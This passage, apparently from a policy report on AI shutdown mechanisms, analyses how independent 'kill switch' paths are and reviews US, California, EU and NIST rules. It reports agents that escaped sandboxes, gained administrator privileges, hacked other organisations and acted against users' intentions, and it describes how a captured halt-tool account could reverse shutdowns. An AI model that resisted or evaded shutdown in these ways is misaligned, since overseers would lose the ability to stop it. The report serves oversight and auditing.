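On 20 July, responders had to remove containers, repositories and accounts separately. A company-wide tool could make the first stop much faster. Whether it also made the shutdown paths more independent would depend, as with a commercial kill switch, on what else it could do and whether the older shutdown methods stayed in place.

Suppose an organisation has three halts with no shared elements, each depending on one account. The table shows how a halt tool with its own account changes the size of the smallest cut set.

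| Design | Size if elements are lost | Size if elements are captured |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate halts and no tool | 3 | 3 |
| A fourth halt through a tool that can only stop | 4 | 4 |
| The same tool, but its account can also reverse the other halts | 4 | 1 |
| The tool replaces the three halts | 1 | 1 |

The third design is the easiest to misjudge. It would pass an ordinary drill, because the three older halts still work when the tool is down. But anyone who takes over the tool's account can restart everything. Giving the tool permission only to stop systems, as with the insurer's emergency accounts, prevents this.

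For OpenAI, an auditor could decide between these designs with the following evidence:

- The issuer of the operators' logins and of the tool's own credentials, and whether the secrets service holds either.
- Every account and pipeline that can change the tool, including the build platform whose tokens agents obtained.
- The source of the tool's list of workloads, and whether that list would have included the checkpoint found on 29 July.
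- The effective permissions of the tool's account, especially any power to restart work or restore credentials.
- A successful halt by the older methods while the tool is unavailable.

The most useful drill would recreate the privileges from the July incident. In a test environment, OpenAI could give a tester administrator rights over the package service and the cluster, along with tokens for the secrets, identity and build services. Staff would try to halt a test agent, first with the new tool and then without it, while the tester tried to keep it running.

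Control Room, a service OpenAI announced in November, may be part of this work. It halts research jobs by withholding model output from them, so it acts outside the kind of cluster that agents captured. That suggests a separate shutdown path, but an auditor would still need to check the service's logins, installation pipeline and administrator powers.

### Later statements and other developers

OpenAI told two members of Congress in a letter that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI developing automated shutdown capabilities for AI systems*. Casar dates the letter to 31 August. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) notes that the company had already described this work publicly, so the letter is weak evidence of further progress.

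OpenAI also paused reinforcement-learning training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. In an August update, OpenAI said that a significant number of workloads involving its Astra model would stay paused until they moved to a more secure environment. These decisions show that the company was willing to accept delays, but they don't test its shutdown paths, because pausing planned work is easier than stopping agents that administer the machines.

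Other developers have reported related incidents. In MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*, lawmakers cite disclosures by Anthropic and Meta of agents that left test environments and hacked other organisations. According to The Decoder, a May 2026 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In some of these, agents escaped sandboxes or gained privileges. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI contributed information to the report.

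Those figures don't measure how many agents gained access to a shutdown path. An agent may be able to edit the scheduler without leaving its sandbox, and escaping doesn't necessarily give it power over the systems that can stop it. To compare companies, an auditor would need each one to disclose what privileges its agents gained, which halts those privileges could reverse and when every copy stopped. OpenAI has published much of the information about privileges and part of the information about when the copies stopped. A company that published less might look safer only because outsiders knew less about its incidents.

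## What laws and official guidance require

An auditor can insist on disclosures like these only if a law, a contract or an adopted standard supports the demand. Such a text can require an organisation to have a way to stop its AI system, several ways, or several independent ways. The US nuclear criteria require independence. The texts on AI mostly require or recommend only the ability to stop the system, which a single console behind a single login can provide.

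### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July. If Congress enacts it, the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), will have 90 days to issue a rule for large AI companies. The rule must require them to maintain "a technical capability" to do four things:

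- stop inference, the process by which a model produces output
- terminate users' access to the system
- suspend access for an account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary has identified as a risk
- shut the system down

A company could carry out all four of these actions through one path. The bill doesn't require separate paths, credentials or administrators. It also doesn't define "shut down", and it doesn't mention the credentials that agents hold at outside services or the jobs those services have already accepted.

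The US AI Kill Switch Act bill only tells the Secretary to consider requiring companies to be able to reduce a system's computing power, disable single capabilities, and move dependent services to a backup. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* instead lists reducing computing power among the abilities that companies would have to maintain.

| Provision | Terms in the bill |
|---|---|
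| Covered system | Developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices |
| Covered company | Operates the system, offers it to third parties and, with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year |
| Covered incident | Sabotage of a shutdown instruction; concealment from a monitor or shutdown mechanism; loss of control; unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage |
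| Incident report | Within 15 days of the company becoming aware |
| Appeal against an order | A petition within 48 hours, which doesn't suspend the order |
| Maximum fine | $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions |

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, presents the bill as an answer to the July 2026 incident, but the bill might not have covered that incident. An unreleased research model caused most of the damage, and the bill's definitions probably exclude a model with no outside users and no revenue. The bill also excludes events during red-teaming or other structured testing. OpenAI's agents were taking a test, although officials could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents left the test environment. The Secretary would have to update the definitions every year and could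 extend them to models without outside users or revenue.

The bill treats sabotage of a shutdown instruction as a covered incident, so its sponsors evidently expected that a shutdown might meet resistance. After such an incident, the Secretary could order the company to stop the system. But if an agent has taken control of the company's only shutdown path, the company will have no way to carry out the order.

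After an order, the company must preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its operational records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. Federal officials must then verify compliance through an audit, operational data, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. An audit could reveal elements that the shutdown paths share, but only after an emergency. The bill doesn't require a test beforehand, although officials could use their general powers to investigate and subpoena documents.

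A company that earns $500 million a year from its system would owe a full year's revenue after 25 days of fines at $20 million a day. A company can avoid a penalty for a minor violation or technical defect by correcting it within 30 days of discovery. This encourages prompt repairs, but two shutdown paths that share a login would not count as a defect unless the rule required separate logins.

CISA could add that requirement without a change to the bill. A rule might require each company to have at least two ways to stop inference that share no account, identity provider or administrator, and to demonstrate each one every year with the other disabled. Like the nuclear criteria, it could permit named exceptions. CISA would also have to publish voluntary shutdown standards within 180 days of enactment, but companies would receive the binding rule three months before that deadline.

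The bill is unlikely to pass. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in early September that AI bills had made little progress in Congress. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### Inventories and emergency powers in other bills

The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in September, would give NIST a year to write standards for deploying agents securely, according to Axios. The standards would include a continuous, machine-readable inventory of agents and tamper-proof logs of their actions. They would be voluntary for most organisations, but CISA would work to have federal civilian agencies apply them, and the bill would press companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them.

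Axios mentions no duty to stop an agent, so an organisation could meet both the inventory and logging standards without having a working way to stop one. The inventory would still help staff stop the right agent, and tamper-proof logs would help an auditor check whether a halt worked, provided that the agent's operators can't delete them.

Three other members of the House published an outline of a SAFE AI Act on 19 November. According to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, the act would create emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Bureau of AI objects that neither this outline nor California's similar proposal specifies what evidence would justify an order. The AI Kill Switch Act is clearer because its table of incidents includes numbers of deaths and dollar amounts, though deciding whether a "loss of control" has occurred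 would still require judgement.

### California's proposed shutdown tests

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers, before training a covered model, to be able to shut it down fully. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that its framework could give the public "a false sense of security", as Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill* reports.

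Newsom returned to the idea of a shutoff in an executive order of 18 September 2026 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). He asked experts to consider one alongside independent audits, but the order did not require a shutoff (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*).

The recommendations followed in November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists verified protocols for shutting down models and state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Developers of large systems would also have to show that they can shut those systems down, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

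According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control to issue an emergency order. The order would take effect at once, although the developer could ask a court to block it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger passed.

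The engineering detail comes from an Arabic newspaper summary, Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. Companies would prepare their shutdown protocols with cloud providers, and the protocols would cover training runs, autonomous agents and access to the model. Independent technical bodies would test the protocols periodically to check that a model can't resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers.

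Testing before an emergency is a clear improvement on the federal bill, which requires verification only after an order. But "independent" here describes the tester, not the shutdown paths. To cover the paths too, the state would have to let the tester choose an element to disable before the test.

The testers may also need protection from the companies that pay them. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, Jefferson Public Radio reports. The experts recommend that the state license auditors and consider assigning their evaluations. This would matter for drills because a company that hires its own auditor can influence which element the auditor disables.

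These recommendations have no legal force. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reports that Newsom has drafted legislation and wants lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office. *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (Focal News, 2026) reports that, as of 26 November, he still needed legislative leaders to agree before he called a special session.

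### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that stops it in a safe state.

This requires only one way to stop the system. Article 15 mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to make a system robust, but it doesn't require them or connect them with stopping the system. Article 14 does use separation of duties for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera against a database. Two people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

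An auditor can test whether the system stops in a "safe state". If the insurer's agent stops while half a batch of payments is still queued, the insurer should be able to explain why that is safe. However, the requirement may not apply to the insurer's agent, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing life and health insurance but not settling small claims.

National Law Review reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the list of uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

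### Voluntary guidance and general security controls

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is voluntary. Its Manage 2.4 outcome calls for mechanisms to supersede, disengage or deactivate a system whose performance or results don't fit its intended use. It also calls for people who understand that they are responsible for doing this. Measure 1.3 calls for regular assessments that involve independent assessors or staff who weren't the system's front-line developers. An organisation could satisfy both outcomes with a single deactivation mechanism and a competent reviewer.

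The May 2026 guidance on AI agents from the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies is more useful on privileges. Its advice on distinct identities, limited delegation and outside reviews of privileged systems gives an auditor good reasons to ask what each agent can access. Its advice on overlapping layers of security supports having more than one way to stop an agent, but doesn't require those ways to be independent.

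The US practices of October 2026, also voluntary, come somewhat closer to addressing independence, because an organisation can't write a shutdown policy for both outages and tampering without considering what a halt depends on. The UK's interim advice of August also supports separate infrastructure.

The best basis for requiring separate credentials may be NIST SP 800-53, a general security standard that doesn't mention AI shutdown. US federal agencies have to apply two of its controls, AC-5 on separation of duties and AC-6 on least privilege, to their moderate- and high-impact systems, and contracts can extend both controls to suppliers. An auditor can use AC-5 to ask why one administrator controls both the stop command and the network block.

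### Whether a mandate would make stopping effective

Perez finds in *The Law of Stop* that missing stops mostly reflect a lack of technical capacity rather than legal authority. On that evidence, a law that only lets officials order a shutdown would often produce orders that nobody could carry out, so a duty to build and test the stop is more urgent than the power to order a shutdown.

The divided control that Perez describes is a reason to place duties on cloud providers, tool owners and businesses that deploy agents, as well as model developers. The AI Kill Switch Act concentrates on companies that sell access to very large systems. If one of these companies stopped its model, the insurer's queued payments would still go out.

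Supporters of a mandate want a minimum shutdown requirement that doesn't depend on each company's goodwill. In the statement from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argues that no law guarantees that developers can shut down their most powerful systems. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that developers who can stop their agents will win customers in riskier markets. The statement also cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability, though the poll doesn't show that such a capability would work.

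One practical objection to requiring kill switches concerns distributed systems. TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* notes that developers might find a kill switch challenging to implement. According to Al Bayan, California's own report acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are difficult to disable. A developer that has published a model's weights can't stop other people from running the model on their own machines. This limits what a mandate can achieve for published models, but it is a weak argument against requiring developers to control the copies they run themselves.

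Customers worry more about disruption. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports concerns about business continuity if the government orders a model to stop. The federal bill partly addresses these concerns by requiring orders to be proportionate and requiring the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure. The usual remedy is a backup model, but if the insurer's software switches automatically to another company's model, an agent following an attacker's instructions may continue on the new one. The insurer should therefore require approval before switching to a backup whenever the first model stopped for safety reasons.

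A mandated switch could also attract attackers, since whoever captured it could cut off every customer at once. According to Anadolu Agency, the bill would have each company carry out the shutdown orders it receives, and Homeland Security would have no direct access to its servers. No single switch would therefore control the whole industry. Attackers could still target each company's switch or the channel that delivers orders, where a convincing forgery could cause an unnecessary shutdown. A company can reduce the damage by confirming orders through a known contact and using accounts that can only stop the system.

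Newsom's 2024 objection that SB 1047 could create a false sense of security may be the most important one for independence. He was criticising the framework as a whole, but a law that accepts one untested console as a shutdown capability could have the same effect. This is a reason to require independent paths and drills, not to drop the requirement altogether, because many systems apparently have no way to be stopped.

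### What each text lets an auditor demand

The entries for bills and recommendations show what an auditor could demand if those proposals became law unchanged. An auditor can base a demand on voluntary guidance only if the organisation has adopted it or a contract requires it.

| Text | Status in late November 2026 | Requirement or advice on stopping | What an auditor can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
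| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | An ability to stop, with no separation of paths | For federal officials, proof that a company carried out an order |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Bill, with standards voluntary for most | No duty to stop in Axios' account | An agent inventory and tamper-proof logs, mainly from agencies and contractors |
| California's recommendations | Proposal | A demonstrated ability to stop | Results of independent shutdown tests |
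| EU AI Act, article 14 | Enacted, applies from December 2027 | A stop that reaches a safe state, for high-risk systems | A demonstration of the stop and an explanation of the safe state |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | A mechanism to deactivate the system | The mechanism and the names of those responsible |
| May 2026 guidance from six agencies | Voluntary | Overlapping layers of security | Agents' identities, permissions and delegation records |
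| US practices of October 2026 | Voluntary | Shutdown policies that cover outages and tampering | The policies and the checks made before a restart |
| SP 800-53, AC-5 and AC-6 | Binding on most US federal systems | Nothing specific to AI | Evidence that no one person holds conflicting powers |
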